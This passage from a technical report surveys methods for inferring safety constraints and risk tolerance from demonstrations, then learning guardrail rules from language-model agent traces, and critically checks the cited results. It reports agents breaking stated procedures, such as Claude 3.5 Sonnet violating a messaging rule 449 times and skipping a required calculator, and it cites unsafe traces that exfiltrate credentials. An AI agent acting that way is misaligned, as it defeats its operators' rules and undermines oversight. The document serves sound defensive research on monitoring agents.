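Even at the lower threshold of 0.014, the risk adds up to about 13% over ten steps. The constraint also applies to each forbidden cell separately. In a corridor one cell wide, with forbidden cells along both sides, six of the eight neighbouring cells are forbidden. Each step then carries a total risk of 8.6%, and ten steps carry a risk of 59%, although the robot never exceeds 0.014 for any one cell. An engineer who wants to limit the risk of a whole run therefore has to add it up over cells and steps.

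### Budgets and prices

An average cost budget does add up over a run. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* infers such a budget's cost function with a loop like that of Malik and colleagues, training a policy within the budget β and adjusting the costs in turn. Each adjustment raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators within β:

c* = arg max over c of [min over π in Π of J(π, c)], such that J(demonstrators, c) ≤ β

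Here Π is the set of policies found so far and J is the expected total cost. If only one policy earns the demonstrators' reward within the true constraint, this process ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrators. The practical version replaces the minimum with a weighted average over the policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. In two gridworlds and two versions of a pole-balancing task, the practical version's mean squared error in the cost was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the neural method of Malik and colleagues.

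The paper fixes the budget β in advance and learns only the costs, because multiplying both by the same number changes nothing. The output therefore estimates which behaviour uses up the budget, in units with no meaning outside the model. To get a risk level, someone has to define one unit of cost, for example as one step in lava.

The fixed value of β can also do harm, because the paper's network outputs only costs between 0 and 1. The argument that the value doesn't matter assumes that costs can be any size. Suppose the true rule is an average of at most 0.1 steps in lava per run, and the observer sets β to 10. Each step in lava would need a cost of 100, but the network can't output more than 1, so a robot could spend ten steps in lava in every run and still meet the budget. A small β avoids this problem, since the network can always lower its costs.

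*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaces the budget with a penalty for each violation. Its example is a driver who normally keeps to the speed limit but breaks it in an emergency. The method learns a penalty for each state, action or feature and subtracts it from the known reward. In the paper's gridworlds, a straight step reduces the reward by 4 and a violation reduces it by 50. An agent that maximises expected total reward will therefore accept up to an 8% risk of a violation to save one step, 16% to save two and 80% to save ten.

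A chance constraint limits risk to the same level regardless of the potential reward, whereas a penalty on risk lets the demonstrator accept more risk for a larger reward. An observer can tell which applies by recording how the demonstrator handles the same hazard when the reward is larger or smaller. The difference matters a lot for safety because a penalty can become too small as rewards grow, as the corrections learned by Yue and colleagues did.

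Glazier and colleagues tested the method with actions that failed 10% of the time, using ten sets of 100 demonstrations. It almost never added constraints that didn't exist and rarely underestimated real ones. But every true penalty was 50, so the tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a minor violation from a serious one. The method converts penalties into probabilities using a logistic function of (penalty − σ)/σ, where σ measures the spread of the rewards. A step with no penalty still gets a 27% probability of being forbidden, so the results can rank steps but aren't calibrated probabilities.

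### Demonstrators who give bad outcomes extra weight

A demonstrator may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, without having a threshold, budget or penalty in mind. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) represents such a demonstrator with a coherent risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfies four conditions. A cost that is never higher than another counts as no riskier. Adding a fixed amount to the cost adds that amount to the risk. Doubling the cost doubles the risk. The risk of two uncertain costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

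Every such rule has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

The set P, called the risk envelope, contains probability distributions over what might happen, and the demonstrator judges each action by the worst of them. She is risk-neutral if P contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if it contains every distribution. CVaR lies between these extremes, because its envelope contains the distributions that give each outcome at most 1/α times its true probability. At α = 0.5, a driver can treat a 30% chance that the car ahead will brake as if it were 60%.

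A set of distributions can explain behaviour that no single distribution can. In an experiment by Ellsberg, people could bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one with an unknown mixture. They preferred the known urn whether the bet was on red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, but an envelope that runs from 40% to 60% red does.

The observer can recover the envelope from what the demonstrator does. Suppose a driver chooses a gap of u car lengths. Her loss is (u − 6)² if the car ahead brakes and (u − 2)² if it doesn't. If she gave braking a weight v, her best gap would be 2 + 4v, which is 3.2 at the true probability of 0.3. She leaves a gap of 5, which is the best gap for v = 0.75. Her loss at that gap is 9 if the car ahead doesn't brake and 1 if it does, so the worst distribution in her envelope is the one with the least weight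 on braking. The lower end of her envelope is therefore 0.75, and this recording doesn't limit the upper end. Each further recording can rule out more distributions.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to decisions over several stages and tried it on ten people in a driving simulator. The participants had to follow another car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car braked, accelerated or did nothing, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. After the participants had practised for about a minute, the researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another.

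The new model reduced the error in predicting following distance for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22% (10.6% on average), compared with a model of a risk-neutral driver. The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. In the envelope inferred for this driver, the probability of braking ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. Another driver stayed about three lengths back and had an inferred envelope close to the true probabilities, so the two models predicted this driver's following distance about equally well.

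The improvement held on data the model hadn't seen, so it isn't just due to extra parameters. However, Singh and colleagues didn't tell participants the probabilities, so the cautious driver may have hated the thought of a collision, or may have believed that the other car braked most of the time. Everyone saw the same manoeuvres in the two recorded minutes, which makes it less likely that some drivers had seen more braking. But slow reactions would also justify a larger gap, and the model gave everyone the same reaction time.

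A person's attitude to risk can also change. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, asked 15 people what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with money at stake. Ten of them changed their choice depending on how much they had already collected. A threshold attached to a state can't represent that, or a forklift driver who takes risks only when she is behind schedule.

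Lazzati and Metelli describe such people with a utility function over the total reward, and show that little can be learned about it from demonstrations in one environment. If the environment is deterministic, every utility function leads to the same behaviour, so the demonstrations contain no information about the demonstrator's attitude to risk. If outcomes are random, two utility functions can both explain the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, yet have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities or rewards change. Demonstrations in every possible environment would identify the function uniquely. Nobody can collect all of these, but demonstrations in several different environments already narrow down the possible functions.

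Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) write in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* that the identifiability of coherent risk measures is largely unresolved. They prove that an observer can identify the risk measure if she can choose the environments and has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one.

### Leaving the risk level adjustable

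If the demonstrations don't determine how much risk the demonstrator accepted, a method can learn the distribution of costs from them and let the user set the risk level. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) uses demonstrations of several tasks to learn a probability distribution over the cost of each action. It then applies conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst part of the distribution. Suppose driving at a certain gap has a cost of 0 with probability 0.8 and a cost of 1 with probability 0.2. The average cost is 0.2, but it rises to 0.5 over the worst 40% of the distribution and to 1 over the worst 20%. A user who moves to a more dangerous road can make the constraint stricter by choosing a smaller tail, without relearning the distribution.

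Yoo and Seo report better safety and success rates for their method than for those they compared it with. They present the adjustable level as a way to correct for experts who are too bold or too timid, but it can do that only if someone knows which they are. The learned distribution may also mix real chance with differences between experts and tasks, so "the worst 20%" of it isn't a probability of harm.

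Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, learn how risky it is to hold one object near another, such as a cup of water near a laptop. They recorded seven videos, each up to two minutes long, of a person carrying objects around other objects on a table. They then define the viability of holding an object at distance d as

v(d) = (share of the safe recording spent closer than d) × (prior probability that the pair is safe)

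and the risk falls as viability rises. A small neural network learns the first factor from the videos. The second comes from ChatGPT 5, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). For planning, the robot keeps far enough away for v to reach 0.1. If the prior for cup and laptop is 0.4, that is the distance within which the person spent a quarter of the recording. (The full method also raises the prior a little with distance.)

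In two scenes with five trajectories each, the method picked the same least and most risky trajectories as 17 human judges. ChatGPT 5 with extended reasoning matched these choices in 9 of 12 attempts and Gemini 3 in 6 of 12. But these models received only the first and last frame of each video, while the risk field used twenty frames. Two scenes are also a very small sample.

The robot experiments are more informative. For each of 16 tasks, 14 people compared the riskiness of four trajectories, giving 224 comparisons. The planner with the risk field came first in 134, and a person steering the robot came first in 62. Two robot policies trained on about 30 demonstrations came first in 14 and 13.

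These results show that the method produces cautious paths, but not that it recovered the level of risk the person accepted. Chen and colleagues state that the risk values can only be compared with one another, and they chose the cut-off of 0.1 themselves. The first factor also depends on the layout of the table. If the person had picked up the cup further from the laptop, a smaller share of the video would show the two close together. The estimated risk would then rise, even though the person was no more careful.

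### Tolerance, ignorance and error

Suppose a forklift driver passes an unfenced ledge on a floor where the true chance of skidding over it is 5%. An observer who uses the true dynamics will conclude that she accepts a 5% risk. If she believes the chance is 1%, she has shown only that she accepts 1%, and a robot that accepts 5% takes a risk she might have refused. McPherson and colleagues' rule has this weakness because it uses the observer's probabilities. The risk envelope has a related weakness because it combines her beliefs with her attitude to risk by design. This is fine for predicting what she will do on the same floor, but not for deciding what risk she would accept if she were well informed.

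She may also have had no choice. As Jonnavittula and Losey found with the coffee drinker and the robot arm, a learner that overestimates what a person can do mistakes inability for preference. If the safer aisle was blocked, or her forklift couldn't turn tightly enough to use it, passing the ledge isn't evidence that she found the risk acceptable. If her route was a poor one, a method that assumes it was optimal will look for costs that make it optimal. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that its own method will do this when the experts are suboptimal.

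Recording the driver again while changing one condition at a time helps to separate these explanations. Five such recordings would be more useful than fifty more under the original conditions. The observer can first tell her the true odds. If she now avoids the ledge, the first recordings reflected a mistaken belief. If she keeps taking it, the observer can clear the other aisle, and then give her practice on it. A driver who still takes the ledge when she knows the odds and has an easy alternative has probably accepted the risk.

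### Whether to copy the tolerance

Even a correct estimate only describes what the demonstrator did. Glazier and colleagues suggest that machines can use a model of human trade-offs to mirror those trade-offs or to draw people's attention to decisions they could improve. The second use assumes that some of the trade-offs are bad.

The level of risk that experts accept can be a reasonable starting point. Experts often know things about a hazard that nobody has written down, and a robot that refuses every risk they take may never finish a delivery. But a risk that is reasonable for one person can be unreasonable for a fleet. A driver who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident per trip and makes a thousand trips a year can expect one such accident in a century. Ten thousand robots that copy her and each make twenty trips a day will average two a day.

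The driver at the ledge also mostly endangers herself, and has agreed to the risk, while a robot with nobody on board endangers other people who haven't agreed to it. The driver may be able to recover from a skid that would send the robot over the edge. And the recordings may come only from drivers who are still working, which leaves out those whose tolerance for risk turned out to be too high.

It therefore seems best to use the demonstrations to learn which outcomes people avoid and how they rank them, and to let whoever is responsible for the people at risk set the acceptable level of risk. The experts' tolerance is still a useful check. If the chosen level is far above what they accept, someone should explain why.

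A limit for a whole run must then be converted into a limit for each step. If the limit is 1% and the robot will take ten steps beside a hazard, each step may carry a risk of only about 0.1%. On McPherson and colleagues' grid, a single step beside a forbidden cell carries a risk of 1.4%, so the robot would have to find a route that avoids the cells next to forbidden ones, or stay where it is.

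## Learning safety rules from the traces of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools to run code, read files, query databases and send messages. Its software logs each call with the arguments and the result. These logs look like the demonstrations in the earlier sections, but the methods described so far mostly don't work on them.

One obstacle is the lack of a world model. Nobody has transition probabilities for a company's file system or for the internet. An observer therefore can't calculate where the agent's other options would have led, or how probable its actions were under each candidate rule.

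Random behaviour is also a poor baseline. An agent that typed random characters would almost never produce a working command, so it would obey nearly every ban and finish no tasks. Bans would therefore have almost no information gain, while rules about finishing a task would have a high gain for any agent that can use a computer.

The biggest difference is that an observer can assume a skilled forklift driver usually follows the rules, but can't assume this of a language-model agent. People want safety rules for these agents because they sometimes misbehave. Finishing a task doesn't show that an agent followed the rules either. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that a tool call can run successfully and still break the policy. Most methods therefore start from traces that someone has labelled safe or unsafe.

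### How AutoSpec revises a set of rules

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled traces to correct safety rules that experts have written for an agent. Each rule combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not". A predicate is a small program that returns true or false for one logged event, such as whether a command deletes files or whether the robot is near a stove. Each domain has 16 to 24 predicates. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule matches any of its events. The labels apply to whole traces because a reviewer often knows that a session went wrong but not which action was to blame.

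AutoSpec repeats four steps:

1. Run the current rules on all the labelled traces and collect the mistakes, which are unsafe traces the rules missed and safe traces they flagged.
2. Find the predicates that best separate the missed traces from the false alarms.
3. Use those predicates to propose edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new rule.
4. Score every edited rule set on the labelled traces. Keep the best one if it improves on the current rules, and otherwise stop.

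The second step uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It takes background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and searches for a hypothesis H such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e, for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e, for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In AutoSpec, the background facts record which predicates are true of which events. The missed unsafe traces are the positive examples and the false alarms are the negative ones. The solver looks for the hypothesis with the fewest predicates, which plays the same part as a penalty on description length.

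The fourth step ranks rule sets by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This score weights a missed unsafe trace and a false alarm equally. If a miss could lead to the deletion of a production database and a false alarm delays someone by a few seconds, the observer should use a score that gives misses more weight.

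### One rule, from traces to formula

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces of scripts. The starting rule flags every network call:

r₀(e) = net_call(e)

It flags nine safe scripts that only run a package manager, a program that downloads software libraries. The predicate is_pkg_mgr is true of all nine, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

r₁(e) = net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)

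One unsafe script still gets through. It sends stolen credentials over the network by starting a second program, which net_call doesn't detect. However, the script does satisfy the predicates rd_cred (reads credentials) and ext_host (contacts an outside computer), so AutoSpec adds a second branch:

r₂(e) = (net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)) ∨ (rd_cred(e) ∧ ext_host(e))

The paper gives a precision of 0.75 after the first edit. The other counts follow from that figure, if the second branch raises no new false alarms:

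| Rule | Unsafe traces caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 9 of 10 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| r₁ | 9 of 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| r₂ | 10 of 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

The second edit is based on a single missed trace, which can't determine the new branch. In the published example, neither rd_cred nor ext_host is true of the false alarms, so either predicate alone would separate them from the missed script. A solver that minimizes the number of predicates should have chosen only one. Justifying both would require more safe traces, such as one from a script that reads credentials to log in to a local database.

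The paper is also inconsistent about whether both predicates must be true of the same event. Its definition requires this, but in the example they are true at different steps. Read literally, r₂ would miss a script that reads credentials in one step and sends them in the next. The temporal logic from the start of the report can state the intended rule:

H(ext_host ⇒ ¬P rd_cred)

This forbids contacting an outside computer at any time after reading credentials. AutoSpec has no temporal operators, so someone would have to write a predicate that tracks earlier events.

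### What 291 traces can support

The code-execution data consist of 191 traces, 91 of them unsafe. The unsafe traces come from an existing benchmark with 25 categories of risk. The researchers got the safe ones by asking a language model for harmless counterparts. The household data consist of 100 traces of simulated robots, 52 of them unsafe.

| Traces | Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
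| Code, main comparison | Starting rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Code, main comparison | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Household, main comparison | Starting rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Household, main comparison | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| Code, 30% held out | AutoSpec | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Household, 30% held out | AutoSpec | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.842 |

The experts' code rules raised 31 false alarms, and their household rules missed 35 unsafe traces. AutoSpec corrected most errors of each kind.

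Ma and colleagues say the main comparison used traces that the program hadn't learned from, but the numbers don't fit this. The household scores cover all 52 unsafe traces in the data set, and both F1 scores equal the final scores on the traces used for learning. In the code domain, the starting rules' scores imply 38 unsafe test traces, but AutoSpec's imply 48. It is safer to treat these figures as a measure of how well the rules fit known data.

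The last two rows are the better test because they come from a separate experiment that held out 30% of the traces. Their scores correspond to catching 22 of 24 unsafe code traces, and 16 of 18 unsafe household traces with four false alarms. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at 73% to 99% for code and 65% to 99% for the household robots. Even the lower end of the household interval is about twice the recall of the starting household rules, so the revision clearly helped there.

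These held-out traces were also quite similar to the ones used for learning. The code benchmark supplied up to four unsafe traces per category, and the split was random. For a held-out trace in a category of four, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the other three was available for learning. The test shows that the rules carry over to new examples of familiar hazards, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The safe code traces may also have made the task easier, because the researchers' prompts asked for operations that avoid triggering the security predicates.

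About half the traces are unsafe, which also makes precision higher than it would be if unsafe sessions were rare. For example, if one session in a thousand is unsafe, a rule that catches every unsafe session and flags 2% of safe ones will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one.

Inductive logic programming contributed a lot to the fit. On the code traces, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.20 when a simpler statistic chose the predicates. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.8 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.7 for the decisions of a language-model classifier. Larger data sets exist for related tasks. *RePolicy* (2026) uses more than 20,000 labelled agent traces to train a model that selects and applies policies people have already written.

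### Rules in natural language

AutoSpec can't express a hazard for which nobody has written a predicate. Constraints in natural language aren't limited to a fixed set of predicates, and language-model agents can read them. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes inferring both a reward and safety constraints from good and bad text demonstrations. In one of the bad demonstrations, a chatbot gives Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. An agent would then learn to maximise the inferred reward while limiting violations of the constraints, especially in the worst cases.

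Their experiment tests much less than this. An agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" and moves through a five-by-five grid to a goal while avoiding a danger zone. The researchers fix the reward instead of inferring it, and the learned constraint is a table of numbers with one entry per state and action, not a natural-language rule.

Trace-level labels also distort the table's values, because training pushes every step of a good run towards 0 and every step of a bad run towards 1. A harmless first step that appears equally often in both therefore ends up near 0.5, as if it were dangerous half the time.

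With a simple policy, the agent averaged 0.83 violations per episode under the learned constraint, 1.10 under a hand-written one and 1.76 with none. All three versions reached the goal safely in only about a fifth of episodes. When a small language model, DistilBERT, chose the moves under the learned constraint, violations fell to zero but the success rate stayed at 20%. With the hand-written constraint, the same model succeeded in 90% of episodes and averaged 0.08 violations. At a 20% success rate, a lack of violations is weak evidence of safe behaviour, because an agent that never left the starting corner would also have none.

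A newer system does produce rules in words. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, improve a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an agent's actions, by learning from the mistakes users report. A language model turns each report into a general policy, such as that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. The system then counts how many cases support the policy (s) and how many contradict it (c), and trusts it only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is high enough:

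confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

With δ = 0.05, for example, a policy that no cases contradict has a confidence of 0.22 if one case supports it and 0.76 if ten do. The confidence threshold can be stricter for policies that allow actions than for those that refuse them. Where similar cases have different labels, the system writes narrower rules. For instance, sharing details with a colleague may be fine for routine coordination but not when the details concern a client's insurance.

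In simulations, the method beat the unmodified guardrail and other systems that learn from past cases, and it still worked when 20% of the labels were wrong. But random errors are easier to average out than a misunderstanding that all the users share.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) found that text rules written by people helped agents built on two small language models, but rules learned from the agents' own traces brought no reliable improvement. The tests covered three text benchmarks, and larger models may do better.

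### Approvals, logs and incidents

Labelling traces by hand takes time, and Ma and colleagues suggest using as labels the approvals and refusals that people already give when an agent asks permission. Their experiments used hand-labelled traces, so they didn't test this.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does learn from such decisions. Its coding agent predicts when to check with the developer, using 13 features such as the size of a change and the number of earlier refusals. In a test with 11 file changes and an imaginary cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that a language-model judge marked as worth checking, plus two others. A comparison agent with the developer's preferences in a written instruction file asked about only two of the four. With an imaginary permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions.

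The test was tiny, and the developers' histories were synthetic. The researchers also replayed 20 decisions three times each, which makes the evidence look three times as strong as it is. The output is a set of weights, so nobody can read it as a rule.

Approvals are also ambiguous as safety labels. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes whether the task authorises an action from whether the user wants the agent to take that kind of action without asking. A user may refuse to let an agent send an email because she prefers to word it herself. She may also approve everything because she is tired of being asked, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) calls approval fatigue. An observer who wants safety labels should ask for the reason along with the decision.

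*AgentGuardian* (2026) avoids individual labels by recording an agent during a trial period in which its behaviour is assumed to be harmless. It allows tool B to follow tool A only if B came directly after A in at least one recording, and it separately restricts each tool's inputs. The sequence rule can be too strict, because it blocks legitimate steps that didn't come up in the trial. It can also be too loose. If one recording goes from reading credentials to formatting text, and another goes from formatting text to sending an email, the rule allows an agent to do all three in a row.

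Other systems learn from failures. *AIR* (2026) writes a new rule or refines an old one after each incident. Over three rounds, its rule sets settled at 9 rules for a coding agent, 11 for a household robot and 6 for an agent that operates a computer, and incidents became much rarer. But each round used the same tasks, so the stable counts aren't evidence that the rules cover new tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives each rule a condition, a forbidden action, exceptions and a safe alternative. It merges two rules only if they restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions, which helps keep the rules from blocking legitimate work.

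In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call automated mining of specifications from demonstrations "nascent". They propose inferring temporal formulas that separate safe agent logs from unsafe ones, as Scarlet does for other kinds of traces. AutoSpec appeared just after their main search ended in May 2026, but it doesn't fill this gap because it can't learn rules about the order of events. Rules that limit quantities are also difficult to learn, since a rule such as "transfer at most $500" needs a number that yes-or-no predicates don't supply. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) extends specification mining to traces that contain numbers and other kinds of data, though its method isn't specific to language-model agents.

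### Stated rules and inferred rules

Many of an agent's rules are already written in its instructions, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract these rules from prompts and tool descriptions and then checks traces against them. It extracts only explicitly stated rules, such as "make one tool call at a time". For an airline's customer-service agent, it found 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps. In a spot check of ten extracted rules, nine were fully accurate and one lacked a condition.

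The tool also predicts a plan for each task. The plan goes beyond the stated rules, so departing from it is weaker evidence of misconduct than breaking an instruction.

The researchers tested AgentPex on 424 customer-service traces from three older models. Of the 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome, 48 contained at least one procedural violation. An observer who used those successes as demonstrations would have learned mostly from runs that broke the procedure.

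The most common violation shows how rules inferred from traces can differ from the stated rules. The instructions forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 449 times, GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did. An observer would conclude from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces that the practice is allowed, and from o4-mini's that it is forbidden. The rule was the same for all three models, so these conclusions reflect each model's habits.

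Stated and inferred rules can also differ because the traces never include a situation where a rule applies. If no customer asks for another customer's address, the traces contain no evidence about the prompt's ban on sharing it. Reviewers may also mark a trace unsafe for something the instructions don't mention, such as sending credentials to an outside computer. AgentPex can't find a rule against this, because it isn't in the text, but AutoSpec can if it has the right predicates.

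The hardest disagreements are over violations that people don't mind. In 11 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did simple arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a fault or a sensible shortcut when the answer is right. If reviewers label such traces safe, AutoSpec will treat the calculator rule's alarms as mistakes and look for an exception to the rule. Before accepting the exception, someone should ask whoever wrote the instructions why the rule is there. It may exist for the rare sums that the model gets wrong, and the labelled traces may not include any.

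## Choosing the demonstrations and questions that separate rival specifications

After scoring and searching, an observer often has several specifications with nearly equal scores. If two of them assign the same probability to each recording, only the prior separates them, and a prior that favours short formulas is weak evidence about what the demonstrator is doing. The observer needs new data, but many kinds of new data would also fail to separate the two.

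She can work out in advance which kinds will help. If the demonstrator follows rule A, each new recording on map M favours A over B by an average of

D = Σ over traces ξ of Pr(ξ | M, A) · ln[Pr(ξ | M, A) / Pr(ξ | M, B)]

nats. Odds of 1,000 to 1 therefore take about 6.9/D recordings, and if D is zero, no number of recordings is enough. D depends on the map, which the observer can often choose. Take the robot with β = 0.5 that goes around some tiles that may be off limits. If the shortcut across them would save two steps, D is 1.3 and she needs about six recordings. If it would save four steps, she needs four, and if it would save ten, she needs two.

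### Why rival specifications tie

Sometimes the hazard doesn't come up in the recordings. Suppose the water is in a far corner of the map, and the robot ends up there only when the wind blows it off course, in 1% of runs. There is a 37% chance that a hundred recordings include no wet robot, in which case they provide no evidence for or against the drying rule. With three hundred recordings, the chance is only 5%, so more recordings of the same kind will probably solve the problem, unless the map has no water, in which case they can't.

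In other cases the situation does come up, but both rules require the same behaviour. Suppose every run starts in the only pool of water, and the robot leaves by a one-way ramp. It then has to visit brown before yellow under both the drying rule and the wrong rule "visit brown before every recharge". More recordings from this starting point would not separate the two rules, but one run from a dry tile would if the robot went straight to the charger.

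*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) reports a tie of this kind in a standard taxi simulation. The specifications "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" accept the same runs, because the simulated taxi can't deliver a passenger who isn't in it. The interchangeable thresholds in the section on risk are another example.

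Qadri and colleagues showed that demonstrations of safe driving can't distinguish "don't hit the wall" from "don't get into a state where hitting the wall is inevitable". Their proof holds whatever the driver is trying to achieve, so adding demonstrations with new destinations doesn't help. To tell the two specifications apart, the observer has to change the brakes or the road surface.

A penalty in the reward can also produce the same behaviour as a ban. Suppose each step reduces the robot's reward by 1 and a shortcut through red saves two steps. If the robot is perfect, any penalty above 2 explains its detour as well as a ban does, however often it repeats the detour. Recordings of an imperfect robot provide more evidence. With β = 1 and a penalty of 3, it would take the shortcut in 27% of runs, so ten recordings without the shortcut are good evidence against that penalty. With a penalty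 of 10, it would do so in only 0.03% of runs, and equally strong evidence would require about 9,000 recordings.

Making the shortcut save more steps is much quicker. If a near-perfect robot still goes around when the shortcut saves twenty steps, the penalty must be at least about 20. No experiment can exclude every penalty, since a larger one is always possible, but the observer only needs to exclude those smaller than the largest gain the robot could get from breaking the rule in use. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also accepts that a penalty can teach safe behaviour, but argues that learned rewards won't transfer efficiently to new tasks unless the learner treats safety explicitly.

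These remedies all assume that the demonstrator is trying to follow the rule. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a robot is succeeding at its goal or consistently failing at the opposite one (see the section on demonstrator models).

### Which bans unlimited recordings would reveal

Suppose the observer has so many recordings from one map that she knows what the demonstrator does in every state. She also knows the reward. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what she can conclude about each action from its reward advantage:

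A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is how much more reward the demonstrator would earn by taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. Take a robot at a junction that always goes north and reaches the charger in six steps, at a cost of 1 per step:

- Going north must be allowed, because the robot does it.
- Going east would take four steps, an advantage of +2. The robot never does it, so it must be forbidden.
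- Going west would take nine steps, an advantage of −3. The robot would avoid it anyway, so the recordings can't show whether it is forbidden.

The paper's method finds the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, so it treats going west as permitted. That is enough to explain this robot's behaviour, but a robot with a different destination may have a good reason to go west.

The paper is inconsistent about ties. Its informal explanation forbids a route that is as good as the demonstrator's but never used, while its formal condition permits it. The formal condition makes more sense, since a robot that always passes a pillar on the left may do so only out of habit.

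So recordings reveal a ban only where breaking it would benefit the robot. The observer can use this to work out how many maps she needs. In the earlier example of a route with three suspect tiles, seven combinations of bans were possible. Three maps would identify the right combination if each had a shortcut across just one suspect tile, with a different tile on each map. Two maps would not be enough, because if the robot can only take the shortcut or avoid it, they have only four possible outcomes, which is too few to distinguish seven combinations.

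In practice she has only estimates of the dynamics and of the demonstrator's behaviour. The paper proves that for every cost function c that truly explains the behaviour, her estimates allow some cost function ĉ with

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ · |(P − P̂) · V_c| + |A − Â| · ζ

Here P denotes the transition probabilities, V_c is the demonstrator's expected future cost, and hats mark estimates. For an absolute ban, V_c is zero and only the last term remains. The factor ζ converts reward into cost, and can be as large as the highest possible cost divided by the smallest non-zero advantage. If the highest cost is 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1, an error of 0.02 in an advantage can become an error of 0.2 in the cost. If the smallest advantage is 2, the same error becomes at most 0.01. The inference is therefore less sensitive to mistakes in the model on maps where every non-zero advantage is large.

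These results are for worlds with finitely many states. Liu and colleagues say that finding the precise conditions for identifying constraints is a long-term open problem, because most of the theory is about rewards. They also describe the guarantees for Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). These guarantees require the true constraint to be in a class that the user supplies, and they concern how well the resulting policies perform. A policy can perform well on the demonstrated tasks even if the learned constraint is wrong elsewhere.

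Using several environments also assumes that the same rule holds in all of them. If drivers at two warehouses follow different rules, no single constraint will fit both well. Liu and colleagues describe a method for mixed data that sorts the recordings by demonstrator and then infers a constraint for each demonstrator.

### Asking about a trace on which two rules disagree

Building a new map takes time, so it is often easier to describe a situation and ask someone who knows the rule whether it would be acceptable. The search method that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published in 2021 labels the short route to the charger unacceptable, as a guess, because the robot didn't take it. An observer who can talk to the demonstrator can ask whether that route is acceptable instead of guessing.

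Roy and Huang's method chooses such questions systematically:

1. Ask the teacher to label a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. List every temporal formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and take the shortest as the working hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and look for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
4. If there is such a trace, ask the teacher to label it and delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
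5. If there is no such trace, the two formulas mean the same thing, so delete the rival without asking.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no rivals are left.

Step 3 looks for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and stops at the first one it finds. The program tries short traces first. If none of them separates the formulas, it reads longer traces one event at a time and tracks what each formula still requires.

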